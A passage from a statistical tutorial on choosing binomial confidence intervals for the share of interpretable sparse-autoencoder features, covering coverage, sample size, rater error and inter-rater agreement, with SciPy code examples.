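Let $\hat p = x/n$ be the observed share and $z = 1.96$.

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace it back to Laplace in 1812. It treats the observed share as normally distributed and estimates the standard error from the sample:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

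Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 also uses the normal distribution, but it computes the standard error at the share being tested. It keeps every $p$ for which $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The centre of this interval lies between the observed share and 50%. Since $z^2$ is close to 4, the centre is almost $(x+2)/(n+4)$. The Agresti–Coull interval uses this approximation by adding two imaginary yes verdicts and two imaginary no verdicts, then applying the Wald formula. For 24 yes verdicts out of 30, it applies the formula to 26 out of 34.

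Two of the alternatives are Bayesian credible intervals, one with a uniform prior and one with a $\text{Beta}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ prior. The second is called the Jeffreys interval, and its limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of $\text{Beta}(x+\tfrac12, n-x+\tfrac12)$.

The mid-P interval modifies the Clopper–Pearson tests by counting only half the probability of the observed result. Its limits solve

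$$P(X > x) + \tfrac12 P(X = x) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X < x) + \tfrac12 P(X = x) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$$

for the lower and upper limit respectively. Both tests reject more readily than before, which makes the interval shorter and removes the guarantee.

| Method | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 61.4% to 92.3% | 82.8% to 99.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
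| Mid-P | 63.0% to 91.5% | 84.6% to 99.8% | 90.5% to 100% |
| Wilson | 62.7% to 90.5% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 62.2% to 90.7% | 81.6% to 100.7% | 86.2% to 102.0% |
| Jeffreys | 63.3% to 91.2% | 85.5% to 99.6% | 92.0% to 100.0% |
| Uniform prior | 62.5% to 90.4% | 83.3% to 99.2% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Wald | 65.7% to 94.3% | 90.2% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |

The Wald and Agresti–Coull formulas can produce limits above 100%, which software usually cuts off.

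When raters judge 24 of 30 features interpretable, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 31 percentage points wide, while the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Wald intervals are 28 or 29. At 29 and 30 of 30, the Clopper–Pearson interval is within a point of the Wilson interval at both ends, and the Agresti–Coull interval is wider than either. The Wald interval fails badly at these counts. If the raters accept all 30 features, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that the sample proved every feature in the dictionary interpretable.

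### Coverage with thirty features

The sum of binomial probabilities used earlier for Clopper–Pearson gives the coverage of any of these methods. Take a true share of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it when the raters accept 26 to 30 features:

$$0.0451 + 0.1270 + 0.2586 + 0.3389 + 0.2146 = 0.984$$

The Wilson interval for 26 of 30 ends at 94.7%, just too low, so its sum starts at 27:

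$$0.1270 + 0.2586 + 0.3389 + 0.2146 = 0.939$$

The Wald interval contains the true share for counts from 25 to 29, but not for 30:

$$0.0124 + 0.0451 + 0.1270 + 0.2586 + 0.3389 = 0.782$$

If the true share is 95%, more than a fifth of samples contain no uninterpretable features. For each of these samples, the Wald interval is the single point 100%, which does not contain the true share. This matters for the table by Kissane and colleagues because three of the twelve GPT-2 layers had an observed share of 97%.

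At a true share of 80%, the methods' coverage rates are much closer. At a count of 19, the Clopper–Pearson interval just includes the true share, but the Wilson interval misses it. That count has a probability of 0.016, so Wilson's coverage is 96.4%, compared with 98.0% for Clopper–Pearson. The Wald interval includes the true share at 19 but misses it at 28, which has a probability of 0.034, so its coverage is 94.6%.

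| Method | True share 80% | True share 90% | True share 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Mid-P | 96.4% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| Wilson | 96.4% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Agresti–Coull | 96.4% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Jeffreys | 93.0% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| Uniform prior | 96.4% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Wald | 94.6% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

Coverage jumps whenever the true share crosses a limit of one of the 31 possible intervals, because the sum then gains or loses the whole probability of that interval's count. The three shares in the table are therefore too few to rank the methods, but every method except Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull has coverage below 95% for at least one of them.

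SciPy's built-in function also computes the Wilson interval, so a short loop can check both methods at any other true share:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom, binomtest

def coverage(p, n=30, method="exact"):
    total = 0
    for x in range(n + 1):
        ci = binomtest(x, n).proportion_ci(0.95, method=method)
        if ci.low <= p <= ci.high:
            total += binom.pmf(x, n, p)
    return total

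coverage(0.95)                     # 0.984
coverage(0.95, method="wilson")    # 0.939
```

### Average coverage or a guaranteed minimum

Much of the dispute is about what a 95% confidence level should mean. In statistical theory, the confidence level is the lowest coverage over all possible values of $p$. Agresti and Coull argued that most people who use intervals understand it as the percentage of intervals that contain the true value when they apply the method to many problems with different true values. On this reading, a good method has an average coverage near 95%, and an average well above 95% is a defect because the intervals are wider than they need to be.

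They therefore averaged coverage over all true shares from 0 to 100%, weighting them equally. For samples of 30, the average was 97.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 95.8% for mid-P, 95.2% for Wilson and 87.5% for Wald. If fourteen autoencoders had true shares spread evenly over that range, about 0.4 of their Clopper–Pearson intervals would miss the true share on average, compared with 0.7 Wilson intervals and 1.75 Wald intervals.

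An average near 95% could hide large errors in both directions, so Agresti and Coull also checked how often coverage was close to 95%. With samples of 30, coverage was between 93% and 97% for 88% of possible true shares with the Wilson interval, compared with 40% for Clopper–Pearson. They recommended the Wilson interval for nearly all purposes and their own method for elementary courses. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) also found exact intervals too conservative and preferred approximate ones, according to Thulin.

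These averages give a true share of 10% the same weight as one of 90%, which fits autoencoder features poorly, since the observed shares for GPT-2 Small ran from 60% to 97%. Agresti and Coull's ranking does not depend on this even weighting, however. They obtained similar results with a distribution concentrated around 10%, and by symmetry these also hold for one concentrated around 90%.

The argument for guaranteed minimum coverage is that a researcher has one dictionary with one true share, so good coverage at other shares doesn't make up for poor coverage at that one. The Wilson interval can have poor coverage when the true share is close to 0% or 100%. For example, the Wilson interval for 29 yes verdicts out of 30 ends at 99.4%. If the true share is slightly higher than that, only a sample with 30 yes verdicts gives an interval that contains it. The probability of such a sample is about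 84%, so the nominal 95% interval has only about 84% coverage at that share.

A larger sample moves the dip closer to 0% or 100% but doesn't remove it. Agresti and Coull calculated that the minimum coverage for Wilson's interval is 83.5% for $n = 10$ and 83.8% for $n = 100$, and showed that it stays at 83.8% in the limit of very large samples. They considered this tolerable because the dip affects few possible true shares. With samples of 30, Wilson's coverage is below 90% for only 0.6% of them. Agresti and Coull's own interval has no such dip, and its coverage never falls below 92% for samples larger than 10.

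Thulin was less willing to dismiss these shortfalls. He calculated the lowest coverage for true shares between 1% and 99%. For samples of 250, the lowest coverage was about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. Even with 2,000 observations, the minimum was no higher than 94% for Jeffreys or Wilson. He conceded that the low points mostly occur when the true share is near 0% or 100%, and that someone who expects a share between 10% and 90% may reasonably ignore them.

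Thulin also pointed out that the binomial distribution is often literally correct. In many statistical problems the model is an approximation, so any guarantee derived from it is approximate too. The number of interpretable features in a random sample is close to binomial if the raters are consistent, so the guarantee is closer to exact here than in most applied work.

The direction of an error can also matter. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a dictionary contains enough interpretable features to be useful will look mainly at the lower limit. Each Clopper–Pearson limit is on the wrong side of the true share in at most 2.5% of samples. Gillibert and colleagues compared 55 methods mainly by this kind of one-sided error. They let the true share vary slightly between experiments, because replications never have exactly the same true value. Mid-P kept the average error on each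 side close to 2.5%, while Wald controlled neither side. They recommended mid-P in general, but thought Clopper–Pearson might be better for comparing an observed proportion with a fixed theoretical value under controlled conditions.

### The price in width and in features

Thulin worked out what the guarantee costs. For a true share $p$, with $q = 1-p$, the expected length of the Clopper–Pearson interval is approximately

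$$E(L) \approx 2z\sqrt{\frac{pq}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

The first term is the usual length of an approximate interval, and the second is the extra length that exactness requires. The Clopper–Pearson interval is longer than the Jeffreys interval by $1/n$, apart from a very small remainder, whatever the true share and the confidence level. The beta distributions suggest why. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit is the lower Jeffreys limit with half a verdict moved from yes to no, and the upper limit has half a verdict moved the other way. Together the two shifts widen the interval by about $1/n$.

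For 30 features, $1/n$ is 3.3 percentage points. The two intervals for 24 of 30 are 30.9 and 27.9 points wide, a difference of 3.0 points, so the approximation works well even for a sample this small.

One can also express the cost in observations. Setting the expected length equal to a desired length $d$ and solving for $n$ gives Thulin's formula

$$n = \frac{2z^2pq + 2z\sqrt{z^2p^2q^2 + d\,pq} + d}{d^2}$$

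rounded up to a whole number. For $p = 0.05$ and $d = 0.05$, it gives 331 observations, and a full numerical calculation gives 329. The Jeffreys interval needs about $4z^2pq/d^2$, or 292. The difference of roughly 40 hardly changes for any true share between 5% and 95%. For short intervals it is close to $2/d$, so halving the length doubles the number of extra observations.

With 30 features and a true share of 80%, the approximation gives an expected length of 32 percentage points for the Clopper–Pearson interval. A Jeffreys interval would have the same expected length with about 24 features, so guaranteed coverage requires inspecting about six more.

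Raising an approximate method's nominal level until its minimum coverage reaches 95% also guarantees coverage, but Thulin found that this generally requires more observations than Clopper–Pearson. For samples of 1,000 to 1,500, the Jeffreys interval would need a nominal level of about 96%. With a true share of 50% and a desired length of 4 percentage points, Clopper–Pearson would need 186 fewer observations than the adjusted Jeffreys interval. Alternatively, lowering the nominal level of the Clopper–Pearson interval can bring its average coverage down to 95%. In Thulin's study of samples of up to 100, this adjusted version often did better than its competitors.

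Some shorter intervals also keep the 95% guarantee. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval is the shortest of these, but its 90% version doesn't always lie inside its 95% version. Blaker's interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, but it sometimes consists of two separate pieces. Thulin left both out of his comparison because of these defects. Neither interval separately limits the error on each side. Gillibert and colleagues found that the error on one side of Blaker's interval could reach 5%, twice the Clopper–Pearson limit.

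### Simulations for small benchmarks

The same question arises in evaluating language models, where a benchmark may have only a few dozen questions and each answer is right or wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests the usual error bars for such benchmarks. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation. For right-or-wrong answers, the CLT interval is the Wald interval.

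They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed intervals for every dataset at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. They compared the Wald interval with the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior intervals and with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to see how much the result varies.

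The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated levels on small datasets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% average that Agresti and Coull had calculated for that sample size. Of the five methods, only the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to the stated level at the smaller sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two and, citing Agresti and Coull, consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice.

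The main simulation favours the uniform-prior interval because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. A credible interval always has the right average coverage when the true values come from its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with other distributions. In one, the accuracies clustered around 83%, closer to the shares that Kissane and colleagues observed for autoencoder features. The mismatch with the uniform prior made the credible intervals too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the datasets grew. Runs with the true accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% gave similar results.

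The simulations are strong evidence against the Wald interval but weaker evidence against Clopper–Pearson, whose coverage was above the stated level, as it is designed to be. Anyone who prefers the Wilson interval because of these results is judging intervals by their average coverage, and Agresti and Coull disagree with Thulin about whether that is the right criterion.

### Which interval to use for thirty features

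The Wald interval is unsuitable for samples of this size, and better methods are just as easy to compute. Its coverage is close to 95% when the true share is 80%, but falls to about 80% when the share is 90% or 95%. Researchers who report a high percentage are likely to be in that range.

The Clopper–Pearson interval suits claims about a single dictionary, especially those that compare its share of interpretable features with a fixed value. For example, the claim "Most live features in this layer are interpretable" requires a lower limit above 50%. Clopper–Pearson is also safer when nearly all verdicts agree, because the true share may then be in the region where the Wilson interval's coverage falls below the nominal level. For 29 or 30 yes verdicts out of 30, the Clopper–Pearson interval is hardly wider than Wilson's.

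Wilson or mid-P is a reasonable default for a table of many layers that readers will use as a general picture. Some intervals will miss the true share whichever method is used, but with these two the average miss rate is close to the stated 5%, and intervals in the middle of the range are about three percentage points narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals. A researcher who wants a probability statement about the true share needs a Bayesian interval and should name the prior. As with one-sided limits, researchers should choose the method before counting the interpretable features.

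For the autoencoders of Kissane and colleagues, the choice of method does not affect whether the interval supports the claim that people would judge most features interpretable. All seven methods give intervals that extend below 50% for Gemma-2B and for layers 8 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, and intervals entirely above 50% for the other eleven autoencoders. For Gemma-2B, with 20 of 30 features judged interpretable, the lower limit ranges from 47.2% with Clopper–Pearson to 49.8% with Wald.

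## What the interval leaves out: the choice of features and the judgement of raters

A Clopper–Pearson interval accounts only for sampling error, which arises because chance decides which features end up in the sample. Its 95% guarantee requires that researchers draw features at random from the set they want to describe. The calculation also assumes that every rater's verdict is correct. The interval does not widen to reflect a sample drawn from the wrong set of features or mistakes by the raters.

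### Sampling without replacement

Researchers don't inspect the same feature twice, so the count of yes verdicts follows the hypergeometric distribution and is only approximately binomial. If the raters would accept $M$ of the $N$ features in a set, the probability of exactly $x$ yes verdicts in a sample of $n$ is

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible samples, and the numerator is the number of samples with $x$ accepted features. The observed share has the same mean as under the binomial distribution, but its standard deviation is smaller, equal to the binomial value multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$.

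| Features in the set | Fraction inspected with $n=30$ | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 0.993 |
| 512 | 5.9% | 0.971 |
| 300 | 10% | 0.950 |
| 100 | 30% | 0.841 |

For a dictionary of 24,576 features, the finite-population correction would narrow a 31-point interval by about 0.02 points. Even if only 2,000 of the features were live, the uncorrected interval would be less than 1% too wide. The hypergeometric version is worth using when the sample is more than about a tenth of the set, so a sample of 30 features would have to come from a set of fewer than about 300.

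The method is the same as before, except that $M$ can only be a whole number. Suppose a small layer has 100 live features and the raters accept 24 of 30. With $M = 64$, the probability of 24 or more is 2.3%, so the test rejects 64. With $M = 65$ it is 3.1%, so 65 stays in the interval. At the other end, the probability of 24 or fewer is 3.9% for $M = 90$ and 2.0% for $M = 91$. The interval is therefore 65% to 90%, compared with 61.4% to 92.3% from the binomial version.

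```python
from scipy.stats import hypergeom

N, n, x, alpha = 100, 30, 24, 0.05
keep = [M for M in range(N + 1)
        if hypergeom.sf(x - 1, N, M, n) >= alpha / 2
        and hypergeom.cdf(x, N, M, n) >= alpha / 2]
min(keep), max(keep)    # (65, 90)
```

When researchers inspect the whole set, the factor is zero and no sampling error remains. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small and found 14 that might have a single role. They may have missed patterns, so the result could still be wrong, but a confidence interval for sampling error would be meaningless unless the 144 heads stood for some larger population.

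### Similar features in one dictionary

Dictionaries contain many features that resemble each other. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features like the "board" feature in the GELU-2L dictionary, each predicting a different token when an earlier pattern repeats. Raters who accept one would probably accept most of the others, which seems to violate the assumption of independent draws.

Similarity between features doesn't invalidate the interval, as long as the researchers draw each feature at random and make a claim only about the dictionary they sampled. The hypergeometric formula contains $N$, $M$ and $n$, but no term for how alike the features are. As an extreme case, suppose the 24,576 features formed 12,288 pairs of near-duplicates, and both members of a pair always got the same verdict. A sample of 30 contains 435 possible pairings, each with a 1 in 24,575 chance of being a matched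 pair. Less than 2% of samples would include a matched pair, and the formula already accounts for those samples.

Similarity between features affects what the share means, because it is a proportion of dictionary entries, not of concepts. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *C2R* how one "mathematics" feature can split into separate features for algebra, geometry and other topics. If a larger dictionary splits one interpretable feature into ten interpretable ones, each is counted, and the share can rise even though the dictionary covers no new subject.

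### Features picked in groups

Dependence becomes a problem when researchers pick features in groups. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most strongly associated with each attention head and estimated that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. They did not use these features to estimate what share of features is interpretable. Someone could try to estimate that share in the same way, for example by choosing three heads at random and inspecting ten features for each.

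Suppose the raters gave all ten features of each head the same verdict, and accepted two of the three heads. The count would be 20 of 30, for which the Clopper–Pearson interval is 47.2% to 82.7%. But only the choice of the three heads was random, and the interval for 2 of 3 is much wider, from 9.4% to 99.2%.

Usually the verdicts within a group are only partly alike. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect

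$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of features per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two features of the same group. A sample of $n$ features then carries about as much information as $n/D$ independent ones. With ten features per head and a modest correlation of 0.2, $D$ is 2.8, and 30 features are worth about 11.

The remedy is to count the independent units. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, a study of unsupported claims by language models, Bronder (2026) replayed 33 cases in three versions each. Two versions of each case supplied the missing evidence, and all 66 of those replays had the desired outcome. But he calculated the one-sided 95% lower limit from 33 of 33, which gives 91.3%. Treating the replays as 66 independent observations would have raised the limit to 95.6%.

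The top ten features per head may also differ from the rest of the dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found such a difference when they asked people to rate features of the small language model Pythia-70M from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Randomly chosen autoencoder features had a mean rating of 52.8. The 30 features with the largest estimated effect on a grammar task had a mean of 62.3, and the 30 with the largest effect on a classifier that guesses professions from biographies had a mean of 81.5. We could learn little about the whole dictionary from an interval calculated from either group of 30. Selecting single neurons in the same way made little difference, as random neurons had a mean of 32.6 and the selected groups had means of 30.2 and 36.0.

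### Claims about other training runs

An autoencoder starts training from random values, so training it again on the same model produces a somewhat different dictionary. A claim that "autoencoders find mostly interpretable features in this layer" is about all of these possible dictionaries, but a sample of features from one dictionary reflects only one training run.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries from three training runs on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. For each known biological concept, they took the feature from the first run that tracked it best and looked for a match in both other runs. They found one for 56% of the features that tracked a particular amino acid, but for only 16% of those that tracked local protein structure and 15% of those that tracked a protein's function.

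These results come from a biological model and don't measure how much the share of interpretable features varies between runs. Two dictionaries could have few features in common and still have the same share. But if the share varies, sampling more features from one dictionary cannot reveal it. Suppose the true share averages 80% across runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The observed share in a sample of 30 features then has a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 7.3 from sampling features alone. With 3,000 features from one dictionary, it would still be about 5 points. To reduce it further, researchers would have to train more autoencoders and sample from each.

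Jedryszek and Crook handled a similar problem in their intervals. When they estimated how much more common interpretable features were among features that recurred across runs, they resampled whole layers instead of individual features. For results about positions in proteins, they resampled whole proteins, because positions in the same protein are not independent.

### Which features count as live

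In the study by Kissane and colleagues, the true share $p$ covers only live features. If a fraction $d$ of the dictionary is dead, and dead features count as uninterpretable, the share for the whole dictionary is $p(1-d)$. With 24 of 30 live features accepted and a fifth of the dictionary dead, the estimate for the whole dictionary is 64%, and multiplying the interval's endpoints by 0.8 gives 49% to 74%.

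The cut-off for calling a feature dead differs widely between studies. Kissane and colleagues required one activation in 100,000 inputs. Marks and colleagues used a batch of 512 tokens, and 12% to 20% of the features in their six attention-layer dictionaries were alive by that measure. A feature that activates once in 10,000 tokens on average has about a 5% chance of activating in 512 tokens, but is almost certain to activate in 100,000.

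The following dictionary of 20,000 features is invented to show how much the choice can matter:

| Group | Features | Raters would accept | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 80% |
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 7,800 (78%) | 19% |
| Rare | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 1% |
| Never active | 3,000 | 0 (0%) | 0% |

On a small amount of text, only the frequent and ordinary features activate, and the raters would accept 9,600 of these 12,000, or 80%. On a larger amount of text, the rare features also count as live, and the share falls to 11,600 of 17,000, or 68%. The share for the whole dictionary is 58%.

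A researcher might instead want to know how often an active feature is an interpretable one. Weighting each group by its share of activations gives

$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.19 \times 0.78 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.87$$

To estimate this quantity, the researcher could pick a random activation from the text and inspect the feature that produced it. This selects features in proportion to how often they activate, so the expected share of interpretable features in the sample is 87%. If frequent features were harder to interpret than others, the weighting would lower the share instead.

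All four percentages are correct, but each is the share for a different set of features. Someone who samples 30 features from the first two groups and finds 24 interpretable gets the usual interval of 61.4% to 92.3%. This interval contains the true share for those two groups, 80%, but not the 58% for the whole dictionary. A paper therefore needs to state how much text it used to filter features and what kind, and preferably how many features passed.

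### Correcting for wrong verdicts

So far, the true share has meant the share of features that the raters would accept, so the raters could not be wrong. Most readers want to know what share of features truly have one clear explanation. Let $p$ now stand for that share, and let $q$ stand for the share that the raters would accept. The Clopper–Pearson limits are then limits for $q$.

As Kissane and colleagues warned, raters might accept a feature that actually responds to several unrelated things, or miss a pattern because it is too abstract to see on a dashboard. Two probabilities describe these errors:

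- Sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability that the raters accept a feature with a clear explanation.
- Specificity, $Sp$, is the probability that they reject a feature without one.

The accepted features consist of correctly accepted clear ones and wrongly accepted unclear ones, so

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Suppose 20 of 30 sampled features have a clear explanation, and the raters have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5. On average, they judge 19 of the 20 clear features and 5 of the 10 unclear ones interpretable. They therefore judge 24 of the 30 features interpretable on average, or 80%, although only 67% have a clear explanation.

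Solving the equation for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires $Se + Sp > 1$, meaning that raters are more likely to accept a clear feature than an unclear one.

If both error rates are known, the same formula converts the limits for $q$ into limits for $p$. Coverage doesn't change, because $p$ lies between the converted limits exactly when $q$ lies between the original ones. For 24 of 30, the limits become $(0.614 - 0.5)/0.45$ and $(0.923 - 0.5)/0.45$, or about 25% and 94%. The interval widens from 31 to 69 percentage points because the formula divides its width by 0.45. To restore the original width, the raters would have to inspect about five times as many features ($1/0.45^2$).

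| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimate for 24 of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 83% | 63% to 97% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 80% | 55% to 96% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 67% | 25% to 94% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 100% | 75% to 100% |

In the last row, the raters are strict and miss a fifth of the clear features, so an observed 80% is about what they would report if nearly every feature were clear. In the third row, the two kinds of error cancel out in the estimate, but the interval is still wider than it would be without those errors.

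With a specificity of 0.5, raters would accept half of the features in a dictionary that had no clear ones. The 18 of 30 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small would then give an estimate of 22%, with an interval from 0% to 61%. For 29 of 30, the formula gives 104%, which one would cap at 100%.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the two error rates, which adds more uncertainty. Suppose they test their raters on 20 features known to be unclear, and the raters reject 10. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the specificity is 27% to 73%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the corrected estimate for 24 of 30 could then range from 32% to 78%, before allowing for the sampling of the 30 features.

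Establishing that a feature is clear also takes a lot of work. For the "board" feature, Kissane and colleagues wrote a program to detect the pattern and compared its output with the feature's activations. They then checked by hand all 68 cases in a million tokens where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive, and tested two other explanations. Few research teams could do this much work for a whole validation set.

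Raters' error rates can also differ between layers. Kissane and colleagues found mostly syntactic features in the heads of layers 0 to 3 and increasingly complex concepts in layers 4 to 9. If raters miss more of the complex ones, the observed share will be lower in the later layers even if the true share is the same. For example, two layers could each have a true share of 80% and raters with a specificity of 0.8. If the raters' sensitivity were 0.95 in the first layer and 0.75 in the second, they would accept 80% of the features in the first and 64% in the second.

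### How far raters differ

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had three annotators judge whether neurons were interpretable, without telling them which came from ordinary language models and which came from models with a modified activation function called SoLU. One annotator judged about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, and the other two about 40%. All three judged about 60% of the SoLU models' neurons interpretable.

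The study used 300 ordinary neurons. If the three annotators had each rated a third of them, the standard error of the difference between one annotator and the other two would be about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. After talking to the annotator who differed, the researchers thought this person had a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore weak activations. The percentage for ordinary models therefore depended on the annotator, as did the apparent benefit of SoLU, which was 40 points for the strict annotator and 20 for the others.

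The raters in a study are also a small sample of possible raters. Kissane and colleagues had two. The judgements of two people provide little evidence about what a third person would accept, no matter how many features the two judge.

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They acknowledged that this influenced the results, and that ratings from a random sample of people would probably vary more. They also noticed that raters often made the mistake of describing features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooking grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Raters with similar training may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove they are right.

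The raters' agreement should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each accept 80% of features at random would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of them. Cohen's kappa is the excess of the observed agreement over this chance level, divided by the largest possible excess. If two raters who each accept 80% of features agree on 84% of them, kappa is $(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, or 0.5.

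In a user study by Jin and colleagues, three annotators each wrote explanations for 30 features and used them to predict whether each feature would activate on 15 passages, making 450 predictions per person. Their predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini in 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of cases. The researchers did not compare the annotators with each other, so these figures do not directly measure agreement between people. If all three saw the same passages, however, the first two must have agreed on at least 94% of predictions, because the first differed from the model on about 10 and the second on about 15, so they differed from each other on at most about 25 of 450.

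This is high agreement about when a feature activates, which is a narrower question than whether the feature has a clear explanation. Passages unrelated to the explanation are easy to classify, and they raise the match rate. When the researchers calculated one score per feature, the correlation between human and model scores was lower, at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators. The 450 predictions also come in 30 groups of 15, so a binomial interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow.

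### What the dashboards don't show

Raters can also agree and be wrong because they all see the same incomplete evidence. The annotators in the SoLU study mainly saw passages on which a neuron activated strongly, which show only whether the neuron has a single meaning when it activates strongly. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that this would correlate well with having a single meaning in general. They later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, because further experiments made them doubt the correlation, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. Kissane and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including passages with weaker activations on their dashboards.

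Both studies have another gap, which Elhage and colleagues pointed out in their original paper. Raters see passages that activate the feature, but few or none that fit the proposed explanation without activating the feature. A feature that activates on a third of all questions looks the same to them as one that activates on every question.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how common this is. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature activates and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it activates. (This is different from the raters' sensitivity, $Se$.) The features came from a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

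Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 may have activated that rarely by chance. A feature that activates on 80% of similar passages would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, but almost never on two or fewer.

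To check whether the new passages were simply poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had human annotators rate them blind. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, the annotators rated 79% indistinguishable from the real examples and only one unrelated. Of 24 passages that did activate the feature, they rated 20 (83%) indistinguishable. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 of 24 runs from 63% to 95%, so the comparison is rough, but most of the generated passages were clearly relevant.

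How much this lowers a percentage of interpretable features depends on what "interpretable" means. A rater who accepts a watermelon feature that misses most mentions of watermelons is mistaken if the feature must activate on most of them, but correct if it only has to activate on nothing else. The 6% also cannot be applied directly to human verdicts, because Tian and colleagues selected the features by an automated score. Their filters removed many features, including rare ones, and left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled from the dictionary. They warned that the filters may favour simpler features.

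### Testing the judges with known cases

Researchers can learn something about error rates by adding cases with known answers. Jedryszek and Crook used a language model as a judge. It was given four protein segments that activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. On 20 test cases with a known amino-acid pattern, the judge was right only 17% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because its answers were limited to 16 tokens. When the limit was raised to 512 tokens, its accuracy rose to 97%. Without the test cases, the researchers might have concluded that the features were uninterpretable.

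To check what the judge was responding to, they also tested a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. The rule found the odd one out in 36.3% of 5,640 trials, compared with 34.3% for the judge. Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The judge had detected real patterns, but its verdicts were mostly about amino acids and provided little evidence about more complex biological roles.

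Researchers could test human raters in a similar way by mixing 30 decoy dashboards into the sample, each showing passages from several unrelated features. If the raters rejected all 30, the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for their specificity would be 88.4%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the corrected estimate for 24 of 30 would then lie between 82% and 84%, so false acceptances would matter little compared with sampling error. The decoys would have to be realistic, because researchers would overestimate the specificity if they were too easy to reject. A random mixture of passages is easier to reject than a feature that has one obvious meaning in its strongest examples and a different one elsewhere.

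## Whether two layers differ

In the table by Kissane and colleagues, raters accepted 29 of 30 features in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small and 21 of 30 in layer 7. The observed shares, 97% and 70%, are 27 percentage points apart. Comparing the two Clopper–Pearson intervals side by side is a poor way to judge whether the true shares differ, because that question concerns both samples together.

### Comparing intervals by eye

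The interval for layer 2 runs from 82.8% to 99.9%, and the one for layer 7 from 50.6% to 85.3%. Because they overlap between 82.8% and 85.3%, a reader might conclude that both layers could have the same true share, such as 84%, and that the data therefore show no difference.

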